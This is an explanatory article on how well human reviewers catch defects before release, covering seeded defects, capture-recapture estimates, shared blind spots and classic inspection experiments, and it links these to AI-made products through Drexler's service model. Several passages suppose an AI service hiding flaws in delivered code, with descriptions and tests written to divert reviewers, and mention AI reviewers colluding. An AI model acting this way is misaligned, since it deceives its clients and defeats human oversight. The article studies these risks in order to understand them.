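# How Well Human Reviewers Verify Complex Software and Engineering Designs Before Use

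## What a pre-release review is and why it matters for AI-made products

Before a program, a chip or a bridge design goes into use, someone other than its author usually examines it and decides whether it is safe to release. This reviewer gets the finished work, some account of what it should do, and a limited number of hours. The reviewer reads the work, perhaps tries it out, and infers how it will behave over years of use in situations they will never see.

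An *artifact* is a finished piece of work, such as a program, a chip layout or a structural design, that people release and then use. A *pre-release review* is an examination of an artifact by people other than its author before it goes into use. The reviewers look for *defects*, meaning anything in the artifact that makes it behave differently from what people intended or required. Requirements are usually written in a *specification*, a statement of what the artifact must do, and reviewers judge the artifact against it. Intentions may never be written down, so a program can follow its specification exactly and still do something nobody wanted.

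Software teams review in two main ways. In a *formal inspection*, reviewers with assigned roles prepare on their own, then meet and record the defects. In *modern code review*, which is lighter, a colleague reads each change in an online tool and comments on it before the team merges it into the main body of code.

### How reviewers read

Reviewers have to understand code before they can find defects in it. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched by video call as ten experienced developers reviewed 25 code changes from their own queues while thinking aloud. The changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000, though the largest was that long because it included a huge machine-generated file.

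In 23 of the 25 sessions, the reviewer gathered context from the title and description of the change, the linked request for the work, and earlier discussion before reading the code. Gonçalves and colleagues described the mental model that reviewers build using a scheme that Stanley Letovsky devised in 1987 for how programmers understand code. It has three layers: the goals of the change, what the code actually does, and the links showing which code serves which goal. A good deal of reviewing happens in the third layer, where the reviewer can find goals that the code leaves out and question code that serves no goal.

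Besides a mental picture of the actual change, reviewers often had one of the change they expected. One of them read a title about a counter for "lazy loads" (data that a program fetches only when it needs it), guessed that the author would count them per request and log the totals, and then found code that did so. Some reviewers also imagined an ideal version, but they would accept a worse solution if it solved the problem without leaving the code messy. Reviews go much faster when the change matches expectations. One reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see", and approved the change.

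Reviewers also know common kinds of defect, which they can look for without working out the whole artifact. Much of this knowledge comes from personal experience, but some of it is public. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* is part of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-maintained list of software and hardware weaknesses. The glossary describes, for example, how SQL injection succeeds when a program takes in outside text, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, and inserts it into a command that it sends to a database. A reviewer who knows this pattern can trace every piece of outside text to the database and look for missing or inadequate checks. Such lists include only kinds of defect that someone has already encountered.

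Reviews vary in depth more than the word "reviewed" suggests. Some of the reviewers that Gonçalves and colleagues watched reached a full understanding of the change. Others covered only certain aspects or parts, and some did shallow reviews, basing their verdict on outside signs such as passing tests or the expertise of the other reviewers. The size of the change was a large part of the reason. Reviewers mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom. With larger changes, they sorted the code by difficulty or broke it into chunks, and one said it was impossible to fit the whole thing into their head. Reviewers actively tested the change in only four sessions. Much of this is sensible, since a change may go through several rounds and several people, and nobody has to understand everything at the start. But someone who relies on a passed review should find out which parts anyone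 read closely.

Gonçalves and colleagues chose people with strong reputations or long experience, so novices may work differently. One participant also suspected that being watched had made them more thorough than usual. The study describes how people review but does not measure what they overlook. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) gives some support to its account of how reviewers build understanding, and adds that they orient themselves before they start reading and make decisions throughout the review.

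Reviewers most often relied on the title and description of the change, which they used in 21 of 25 sessions and which the author normally writes. Several reviewers also liked to agree on the solution with the author beforehand. Reviewers therefore judge the work largely by a standard that its author supplied. This saves everyone time when the author is careful and honest. But if the author has misunderstood the goal, the reviewer is likely to misunderstand it too, and an author who is hiding something can use the description to help conceal it.

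### Four different jobs

"Checking" an artifact can mean at least four things, which are worth separating because the evidence on how well people do them differs. Suppose a clinic runs a small program every night that deletes patients' records once the retention period is over. Staff can exempt a patient by typing a name into a form.

A pre-release review can find honest mistakes. For example, a clinic's program might delete patient files after a retention period. The clinic's written rule counts that period from the patient's last visit, but the program's author, in a hurry, counted from the first. Every night the program deletes the files of some people who still come in. An author who makes this kind of mistake wants the reviewer to find it, so they describe the code sincerely, write tests meant to help, and answer questions honestly. The reviewer can also check the code against the written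 rule.

**Finding vulnerabilities.** A *vulnerability* is a defect that lets an attacker cause harm. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines it as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. The clinic's form might paste whatever the staff type straight into a database command. Tests with ordinary names would pass, but a well-chosen fragment of database language could wipe every record, so the reviewer has to think of input that no honest user would type. Some definitions that NIST collects also cover security procedures and internal controls. The clinic could fail there too, for example by letting all its staff share one password, and the reviewer would not find that by reading the program.

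Reviewers may also have to find flaws that the author has hidden. For example, a program written for a clinic might contain a condition that does nothing until a certain date, then copies each record to an outside address before deleting it. The author knows where the condition is and roughly how the reviewer works, and has written the description and tests to draw attention away from it. The equivalent in chips is a *hardware trojan*, a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Chip inspectors can sometimes compare the chip against a *reference design*, a trusted version of it. A newly written program usually has no reference design, because a clinic that already had a trusted version would not have needed a new one.

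**Judging whether the specification is right.** Suppose a clinic's rule is to delete records after seven years, but the law requires keeping them for ten. A program that follows the rule perfectly will destroy records illegally, and a reviewer who only compares the code with the rule will find nothing wrong. Engineers have long distinguished *verification*, which in NASA's usage proves that a product conforms to its requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether it is the right product. NASA engineers validate a product for its customers and users, against their expectations and in the environment where it will work. Better tools help more with verification than with validation. A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical proof, checked by a program, that an artifact meets its specification. Such a proof could show beyond reasonable doubt that the clinic's program deletes records after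 exactly seven years, but someone would still have to ask a lawyer to find out that seven is the wrong number.

A single line of code can fall under more than one of these headings. An unguarded form is a vulnerability whether the author left it that way by accident or on purpose, and the code alone often doesn't show which. The jobs differ in how much the reviewer can take on trust and what the reviewer can compare the artifact with. A team's excellent record of catching slips is therefore only weak evidence that it would catch flaws planted by a dishonest author, and no evidence that anyone picked the right retention period.

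The *detection rate* of a review is the share of the defects present that it finds. Outside an experiment, nobody has a full list of those defects, so researchers insert *seeded defects* on purpose to measure the detection rate. *Residual defects* are those still in the artifact after the review, and they matter more for a release decision than the ones the reviewers found. A *false alarm* is a reported defect that turns out not to be one. False alarms take up time, and they need to be counted alongside the detection rate because a reviewer could find every defect by flagging every line. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of defect that most or all reviewers miss, so adding reviewers does not help.

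### A bounded service, a lasting product

People were reviewing programs and bridges long before AI could write or design anything. AI raises the stakes because one influential idea for keeping powerful systems safe is to limit what each of them does. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the case at length. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had pictured a single system that pursues its own goals in the world and keeps rewriting itself to get better at it. Drexler proposed that very capable AI could instead come as a large collection of services, which are tasks that systems perform for clients. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Developing new services would itself be a service.

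Drexler's standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. The system may need enormous knowledge of the world to translate well, but it has no use for plans that reach past the end of the document. Drexler also argues that if developers optimise a system hard for a narrow job and penalise computing time, the optimisation tends to strip out any ability the job doesn't need. He wants to keep the development of AI systems separate from their use, so that each released version stays fixed and people can test it extensively beforehand.

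Translation is a convenient example in one respect, though. A translated letter does nothing until somebody reads it. A program does things by itself.

Suppose the clinic orders its deletion program from an AI service that has one hour, a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. The service stays within these limits, delivers the program and stops. The clinic then runs the program every night for eight years. Two other clinics take copies, and one adapts its copy to a new records system. If the program counts from the first visit, it destroys the wrong files at all three clinics for as long as it runs. Switching off the AI service would not help, because it has already stopped. People can limit the consequences only by checking the product before release and, where the damage can still be undone, during use.

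The events in the three clinics are *downstream effects*, meaning what happens because people use an artifact, copy it, modify it or combine it with others. Limits on the process that makes an artifact do not limit these effects.

Drexler writes that when a system has a bounded objective, remote and long-term effects contribute nothing to its score, so it does not optimise for them. This should reassure a designer who worries mostly about AI systems with long-range schemes of their own. The service in the example has no reason to plan the loss of records in year six, but the records disappear without anyone planning it. Drexler also suggests penalising the system for unintended effects that people would care about, so that harder optimisation should reduce them. This can work for effects that the system foresees. He notes a similar limit in AI models that predict human approval, which can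 judge the intended consequences of an action and still miss the unpredictable, unintended ones. Ordinary programming mistakes usually have unintended consequences that are hard to predict.

He also notes that AI systems that only give advice inevitably affect the world through their clients' actions, which blurs the line between advising and acting. A program blurs it further, because the clinic has to accept it only once, whereas a person has to follow advice each time.

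Drexler's proposal includes review. In the AI engineering service he sketches, the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Only designs that pass screening and a comparison with rivals are deployed, and people then monitor how they behave. He points to checks that developers of complex systems already use, such as independent reviewers, competing proposals, and teams who attack a design to find its weak points, and he expects AI to do a share of this work. An *AI reviewer* is an AI model that people use to look for defects in an artifact. Drexler thinks that a group of such systems would collude to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions. When artifacts go on acting after their maker has stopped, the safety of the whole arrangement depends on how much these checks catch, which can only be determined by measuring it.

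Even perfect checks would not solve the clinic's fourth problem, the wrong number in the rule. Drexler makes the general point that effective human oversight "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm. He compares them to news that spreads whether or not it is true, and food that stimulates appetite whether or not it is healthy.

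The reviewers whom Gonçalves and colleagues watched could ask the author why the code was written as it was, and they relied on being able to. A reviewer can't do this when the author is an AI service that stops after an hour and keeps no memory. The clinic can restart the service and ask, but the new run, much like the reviewer, has only the finished code to go on. The reviewer also can't be certain whether to look only for honest mistakes and vulnerabilities or also for flaws the AI model might have hidden. Hidden flaws are much harder to find, especially when the code's description and tests come from the same model, and researchers dispute whether people can check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves at all.

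## How to estimate what a review has missed

Suppose two people review the clinic's deletion program and report 16 defects between them. Nobody can tell from that list whether the program originally had 17 defects or 50. Whoever decides whether to release the program needs an estimate of how many remain. They can get one by planting known defects and counting how many the reviewers find, by comparing the defects each reviewer found separately, or by waiting to see what goes wrong in use. The calculations are simple, but they rest on assumptions that real reviews break, and the resulting error usually makes the review look more thorough than it was.

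### Seeding

Seeding is the most direct way to measure a detection rate. Before the review, someone who will not take part inserts defects into a copy of the artifact and records each one. The reviewers work as usual, without knowing where the seeded defects are. Afterwards, the organiser sorts their reports into seeded defects, real defects and false alarms.

If the reviewers find 15 of 20 seeded defects, their detection rate on those is 75%. If they also find 30 real defects, and they find real defects as readily as seeded ones, then those 30 are 75% of the real total:

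real defects present ≈ real defects found × seeded inserted ÷ seeded found = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40

If reviewers find 15 of 20 seeded defects along with 30 real ones, about 10 real defects remain. That estimate is rough because 20 seeded defects are a small sample. The reviewers' true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, which would mean 34 to 56 real defects in total and 4 to 26 still unfound. Finding 75 of 100 seeded defects would narrow the total to between about 36 and 46, but few organisations will plant that many.

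Steve McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) advises that seeded defects should cover everything the program does and every level of severity, from crashes to cosmetic faults. People often forget to remove these defects, or introduce new errors while removing them, so McConnell suggests creating each one by adding only a line or two that can be safely deleted later.

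This rule is useful, but it makes the seeded defects less like real ones. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, a 2020 paper on combining several small seeded changes, cites two studies of real faults. In one, more than half of the faults involved more than two places in the code, and in the other more than 70% did. A reviewer can spot a wrong comparison sign by reading one line, but has to keep three functions in mind to spot a fault that arises because they interpret a date differently.

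*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces seeding to a 1972 proposal by Mills for software testing, and reports a 1984 objection by Musa and others that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones. Recent measurements on AI reviewers support this objection. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gave twelve AI models the same 42 chip designs, once with bugs that an AI model had made while writing the design and once with small artificial changes. The models missed 28 of 504 naturally occurring bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so an estimate based on the artificial bugs would have predicted about a third of the actual misses. A plausible explanation is that an artificial change, such as a swapped operator, alters a single visible symbol, while the other bugs sat inside code that the model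 had generated to look right.

The gap between results on synthetic and real defects can be much larger. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored AI code reviewers with F1, a measure that rewards a high detection rate and penalises false alarms, and reported 0.847 on synthetic defects and 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic defects typically touched about five lines, followed well-known patterns and came one at a time. Human reviewers may not show a gap of the same size, but these reasons for it apply to them too.

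Seeded defects can also be too hard to find. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) studied software tests rather than reviewers and concluded that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, perhaps because people like to plant clever faults. Faults a program generated through simple edits behaved much like real ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones, so careful seeding can at least produce defects that look realistic, though they may still be easier or harder to find than real ones.

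The best seeds are probably old defects from the organisation's own work, especially ones that earlier reviews missed. Researchers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center did something like this in the experiments whose data Briand and colleagues later used. They took defects found in later stages of development and put them back into two specifications. It also helps to repeat the calculation with a pessimistic detection rate. If reviewers find 75% of seeded defects but only 60% of real ones, the 30 real defects they found imply a total of 50, so they missed 20 instead of 10.

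### Comparing what two reviewers found

Two reviewers who work separately can supply an estimate without any planted defects. Biologists use a similar method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish or deer. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carry marks, the first catch must have covered most of the population. In a review, each reviewer's list of defects serves as one catch.

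Say reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10, so A's detection rate seems to be 60%. If A's 12 defects are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates the total as 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain. The formula fails when the lists have no defects in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's variant avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. For the same review, it estimates a total of 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

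For the result to be right, several things must hold:

- Both reviewers examine the same unchanged artifact.
- They work independently. If they talk beforehand, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. If one looks for security problems and the other for wrong arithmetic, their lists overlap less and it comes out too high.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the defects. One reviewer may be better than the other, but no defect may be harder than the rest.
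- Someone has removed the false alarms and matched the lists correctly, since two people can describe one defect in different words and places.

Defects differ in difficulty, so the third condition fails in nearly every review. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their findings overlap heavily and the formula underestimates how many defects they missed.

Briand and colleagues tested how accurately capture–recapture methods estimate the number of defects in a document. They used data from NASA experiments in which software professionals had separately read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the readers into every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the actual number of defects. With two readers, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate was typically 45% too low, which means an estimate of about 16 for a document with 29 defects.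 With three readers, the corresponding method was still 34% too low. Briand and colleagues considered errors above 20% too large to be practical, and no method they tried gave satisfactory results with fewer than four readers.

An organisation that knows its estimates run 45% low may not be able to correct them by scaling them up. Briand and colleagues tried this without success, multiplying each estimate by a correction worked out from the other documents. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. Scaling also increases the variance of the estimates, roughly threefold for two readers.

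With four or more experienced reviewers, they recommend the *jackknife* estimator, which allows defects to differ in difficulty. It looks at how many defects only one reviewer noticed, since a long list of these suggests that there are more that nobody noticed. In its simplest form, for k reviewers:

total ≈ different defects found + (defects found by only one reviewer) × (k − 1) ÷ k

If four reviewers find 24 different defects, 8 of which were each found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 24 + 8 × 3 ÷ 4 = 30, so the review missed an estimated 6.

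Most reviews do not have four reviewers. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, defend using capture-recapture with two reviewers, arguing that a manager only has to decide whether to review again. An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the reviewers find 20, and the organisation wants at least 57% found. An estimate that is 20% too low gives a total of 24, so the review seems to have found 83% of the defects when it found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the manager would correctly decide not to review again.

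One study simulated reviews of documents with 30 defects under 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty, running each combination 1,000 times. Chapman's formula performed best for two reviewers, and it helped most when they were weak. When each had a 27% chance of finding any given defect and the organisation wanted 70% found, the formula led to the right decision on whether to repeat the review in 77% of runs, and those reviews nearly always needed repeating. The results were worse when a third of the defects were very hard for both reviewers and the rest were easy. Together the reviewers found about 67% of the defects, just under the 70% requirement, and the formula was right in only 38% of runs, almost exactly as often as passing every document without an estimate.

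El-Emam and Laitenberger admit that the results are "not fully satisfying" and that the accuracy of the decisions is often below 70%. They therefore disagree less than it seems with Briand and colleagues, who include El-Emam. The overlap between two reviewers' lists can warn of missed defects when the lists barely match, but it is poor evidence that an artifact is nearly free of defects.

Other studies mostly agree that the method underestimates the number of remaining defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, found the same. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents that students had written for a real project, containing mistakes they had made naturally. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years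 research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that there was little experience of using capture-recapture at work.

An easier check is to ask the reviewers how much they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero. Some guesses will still be far too high or far too low, and a manager cannot inspect the reasoning behind them. But a guess that differs widely from the calculated figure is a good reason to look again.

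### Counting what surfaces later

Once people use an artifact, they start to run into the defects that the review missed. The organisation can then calculate a detection rate from real defects:

detection rate ≈ defects found in review ÷ (defects found in review + defects found later)

*Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) uses the terms inspection yield and defect removal efficiency for the share of known defects that a review caught. If a clinic's reviewers found 30 defects and its staff and programmers later found 20 more, the yield is 60%. McConnell applies the same calculation to all the checking before a release. In his invented example, one version of a product had 650 defects reported before release and 50 after, so the checks caught about 93% of the known defects.

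The number of defects found after release keeps growing, so the share a review seems to have caught keeps falling. If the clinic's review found 30 defects and 5 more have surfaced after a month, it seems to have caught 86%. After a year, with 15 more known, the figure is 67%, and once 20 are known, perhaps in year three, it is 60%. A manager who compares last month's review with one from three years ago may therefore wrongly conclude that reviewing has improved. It is fairer to compare all reviews at the same age, say twelve months after release.

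The number of defects reported depends as much on how heavily a program is used as on how much time has passed. The clinic will not discover that its program mishandles 29 February until a 29 February comes. A program that a million people run will have many reported defects, while an equally bad one that nobody runs will have none. A program with a serious vulnerability may work perfectly for years until an attacker or a security researcher looks for it. Some defects also do damage that nobody traces back to the program. The count is therefore always a minimum, and the yield calculated from it is a maximum.

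Testing reviewers on bugs discovered later has an advantage over seeding, or planting defects deliberately, because the bugs are real. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes such a test for AI reviewers. The test starts with bugs that people later confirmed by changing the code, including bugs the original reviewers missed, and traces each one to the change that introduced it. An AI reviewer then examines that change, and the test records whether the reviewer identifies the bug. A company could test its own staff the same way on bugs from its own history, provided the reviewers did not already know about them. The test still leaves out every bug that nobody has found.

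### Adding more reviewers

If a single reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is a second. Let p be the chance that one reviewer finds a given defect. The chance that they miss it is 1 − p, and if k reviewers miss things independently of each other, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So the group's detection rate is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of finding any given defect, two reviewers will find 84% of defects on average and three will find 94%. If the chance is 30%, it takes seven reviewers to find more than 90%.

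Independence is a strong assumption, because reviewers often have the same training, work from the same checklist, and, as Gonçalves and colleagues observed, rely on the author's description of the change. If nobody in the group can see a third of the defects, then no number of reviewers will find more than two thirds. The table compares two groups whose members each find 60% of all defects. In one group, the members all miss the same third of the defects, and each finds 90% of the rest.

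| Reviewers | Detection rate if all miss independently | Detection rate if a third of defects are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% |

A test of one reviewer cannot separate the defects reviewers can see from those they can't, and neither can the overlap estimate. Suppose there are 30 defects, 10 of them invisible to reviewers. Each of two reviewers finds 18 of the 20 visible ones, and 16 of these are the same. The formula estimates the total as 18 × 18 ÷ 16, or about 20. The reviewers have found 20 between them, so almost none seem to remain, even though 10 do. Invisible defects appear on no one's list, so no formula that uses only the lists can count them.

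Even partial blind spots reduce what a group finds. When some defects are harder than others for every reviewer, the group finds fewer than the formula predicts from its members' average. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment by Porter and colleagues that compared code inspections with one, two and four inspectors. Two did clearly better than one, but there was little difference between two and four. If each inspector had independently found 40% of the defects, going from two to four would have raised the detection rate from 64% to 87%. Shared blind spots would explain the result, but so might inspectors reading less carefully because they knew three others were reading too.

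*Bigger Isn't Always Better* compared five AI models as reviewers. Four found none of the bugs that made programs slow, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. The models saw only the changed lines, which do not show how much data the program will handle or how often it will run that code. There would have been little point in adding a sixth model that saw the same lines. A tool that analyses the structure of the code, or a person who knows how large the database is, could help because they have different information.

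An organisation that wants a higher detection rate should choose reviewers who differ from each other, or give them different things to look for. However, this makes the overlap between their lists a poor basis for estimating missed defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger warn against using their method with reviewers who look for different kinds of defect, because a small overlap then reflects the division of labour. A review leader with enough people can have two of them read everything independently, for the estimate, and give the rest special tasks. Seeding can expose a blind spot, but only if the person who chooses the seeds thinks of that kind of defect. Defects that surface after release are a better guide. If half of last year's escaped defects involved dates, the reviewers are probably weak on dates, whatever the estimate from their lists.

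### What a clean review shows

When reviewers find nothing, the chance that a defect remains depends on how likely a defect was beforehand and how often reviewers catch that kind of defect.

Take 100 programs of a sort that has a serious defect half the time, and reviewers who catch 60% of such defects. Of the 50 bad programs, the reviewers catch 30 and pass 20. Assuming that they raise no false alarms, they also pass all 50 good ones. That makes 70 clean reviews, and 20 of those programs have a serious defect, which is about 29%. In general:

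chance of a defect after a clean review = prior × (1 − d) ÷ [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)]

where *prior* is the chance of a defect before the review and d is the detection rate. The 60% is not a pessimistic choice, since El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. After a clean review, the chance that a program has a serious defect is 4% if one program in ten has one to begin with, and 78% if nine in ten do. A second clean review would lower the original 29% to 14% if the reviewers are independent, but only to 25% if they share the blind spot in the table above. If reviewers have no chance of seeing a certain kind of flaw, a clean review doesn't change the probability of that flaw.

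The prior usually comes from past projects. In an example McConnell invented, earlier versions of a product had 7 to 10 defects per thousand lines of code over their lifetime. Suppose a new piece of a thousand lines has seven defects, and a review has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. About one such review in 600 would find none of them. When a review does find nothing, the most likely explanation is that nobody really read the code. McConnell describes a similar case with a compiler. A colleague added several hundred lines to a program and got no errors the first time he compiled it, because he had put the new code in a section the compiler was ignoring.

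### Why the share of comments about defects is something else

People sometimes judge reviews by the share of reviewers' comments that concern defects, which is much easier to get than the detection rate. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2015 that this share was about 15%, and concluded that reviews often fail to find the defects that should block a change. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the figure does not measure the detection rate. By analogy, it notes that about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, yet smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers.

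The percentage of review comments that point out defects doesn't show what percentage of the defects the reviewers found, because the two have different denominators. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them each point out a different defect. The first percentage is 15% whether the code had 15 defects and they found them all, or had 150 and they found a tenth. It would also rise if the reviewers stopped commenting on names and layout, even if they found no more defects.

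According to the same essay, if reviews had averaged four comments each, more than half of them would have included a comment about a defect. The figure is actually 48% if such comments fall at random, and lower if they cluster in a few bad changes. In any case, a review that finds one defect may have missed five others. Calculating a detection rate from review comments requires an estimate of the total number of defects, made by one of the methods above.

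## Reviewing code for ordinary mistakes

Setting up a code review means deciding how many people will read the code, how they should read it, how much to give them at once and whether they need to meet. Researchers have tested these choices in experiments with working programmers. Most of the experiments date from the 1980s and 1990s and concern formal inspection, so they apply only indirectly to modern code review. But the researchers either assigned reviewers at random or knew how many defects the code contained, while those who ran the later studies of modern code review discussed below did neither.

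### Fagan's inspection

Formal inspection comes from IBM. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), had programmers inspect each piece of work at least twice, once when the design was detailed enough to code from and again when the code first compiled without errors. A team normally had four members: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. The moderator had to be a competent programmer and preferably came from an unrelated project. An inspection went through five steps:

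1. Overview. The designer explains the work to the team. Code inspections can skip this step.
2. Preparation. Each member studies the material alone, along with a ranked list of the kinds of error that recent inspections found.
3. Meeting. One member, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others interrupt with questions, and the moderator records each error, its type and its severity.
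4. Rework. The designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up. The moderator checks every fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan did not let the team look for solutions during the meeting, because he thought a team works best with one objective at a time. He also limited sessions to two hours, since teams found fewer errors after that.

For operating systems and similar software, team members covered about 125 lines an hour while preparing and then about 150 lines an hour in the meeting. With four people, the whole process took 90 to 100 person-hours, apparently for every thousand statements. Reviews of business programs went four to six times faster.

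The 82% detection rate often quoted from this paper comes from a program of 4,439 statements written by two programmers at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use turned up no more. The 82% combines both inspections, so a team that only reviews finished code should expect less. It also leaves out any errors that had not appeared after six months of use. The program took 46.5 programmer-days instead of the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted, but no second team built the same program without inspections, so the prediction may have been too high.

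### Reading code or running it

Reviewers would be wasting their time if tests found the same mistakes more cheaply. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared the two directly. Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in small programs using three techniques:

- *Code reading by stepwise abstraction.* The reader works out what each small piece of code does, builds these up into a description of the whole program, and compares that with the specification.
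- *Functional testing.* The tester chooses inputs from the specification, including values at the edge of what the program should accept.
- *Structural testing.* The tester adds tests until every statement in the program has run at least once.

*A comparison of software verification techniques*, a report on work in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, found that code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost and structural testing was the least effective. This report and Basili and Selby's probably describe partly the same experiment, so they should count as one result. Code reading showed no clear advantage among the students in Basili and Selby's study.

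Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran a similar comparison with students and got the opposite result, with both kinds of testing doing better than code reading. The success of code reading also varied a lot from program to program. Reading may depend more than testing on experience, which would explain why professionals did best with it. But the programs and faults also differed between the experiments, and Basili and Selby had only 34 faults in total.

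These experiments do not show that reading code is generally better than testing it. Teams rarely have to choose between the two, because programmers usually run their code before anyone reviews it. The reviewer is then left with the mistakes the author's tests missed, and can also find problems that no test detects, such as a misleading name or the same logic repeated in three places.

### How many reviewers

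*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports the experiment with one, two and four inspectors that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite. It involved developers at Lucent Technologies who were writing a compiler for telephone-switch software. The compiler had over 55,000 new lines of code. Team size mattered to Lucent because a typical release of the switch software needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more people.

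Over 18 months the researchers randomised 88 inspections of pieces of code averaging about 300 lines. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to one team and others to two. With two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

Pairs of reviewers found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Splitting the same number of people into two teams made no difference either. Repairing the code between two sessions brought no reliable gain, and with two-person teams it doubled the typical wait before the meeting, from about 10 working days to 20. The 20-day figure comes from only four inspections, because the researchers dropped the arrangement when they saw how long it took. The other arrangements did not slow the project noticeably.

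Four reviewers did no better than two, which is odd because reviewers preparing alone rarely found the same defects, so four should have found about twice as many. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams threw out more of the reported issues in the meeting, and suspected that some of these were real defects. Only 13 inspections used a team of four, so variation between inspections could also have hidden a moderate advantage.

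The lack of overlap also suggests that many defects remained. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but judged it unsuitable partly because the lists often had nothing in common. They reported defects found per thousand lines instead, which allows comparison between review arrangements but does not show what share of the defects any of them caught.

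*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined why some inspections of a compiler's code found more defects than others. Team size, repairs and the number of teams together explained about 2% of the variation in defects found. The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and the presence of two particular reviewers explained nearly half.

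The effect of the code is hard to interpret, because a longer or more difficult piece probably has more defects to find. The differences between reviewers are better evidence of skill. One of the two standout reviewers found almost as many real defects as style and maintenance issues. Some of their colleagues raised many issues that the meeting rejected, and others raised hardly any. The researchers singled out the two reviewers after seeing the data, so the pair's advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated. Even so, a review leader would probably gain more by giving the hardest code to the best reviewer than by adding a third and fourth person.

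Familiarity with the code also matters. In the Microsoft research that Entropic Thoughts discusses, code authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review there. Authors may value a comment for reasons other than catching a defect, but a newcomer should probably not be the only reviewer of risky code.

### Whether to meet

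Fagan expected the team to find most errors during the meeting, but later studies measured a much smaller share. Porter and colleagues cite one estimate that people first notice about 25% of defects in the meeting, and a study of 50 design inspections where the figure was 5%. In their own experiment it was 30%. In an earlier experiment with graduate students, the defects first found in the meeting were cancelled out by those that people had noticed on their own but never brought up.

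The 30% may mean that discussion helps, or that reviewers arrived badly prepared and did some of their reading in the meeting. Porter and colleagues suggest that design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, which would explain the 5%. Modern code review avoids the wait by dropping the meeting, but it relies entirely on what each person does alone.

### What to tell the reviewers

The reviewers at Lucent had no checklist and no assigned point of view. Many organisations use checklists, but these usually list mistakes that somebody has already made and often do not explain how to look for them. *Perspective-based reading* assigns each reviewer the viewpoint of someone who depends on the code and a task to carry out from that viewpoint.

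Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, tested this with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. The company had reason to take part because it estimated that each defect found in integration testing, when engineers test the parts of a system together, cost about 5,000 German marks to detect and fix. Typically, half of these defects came from the code.

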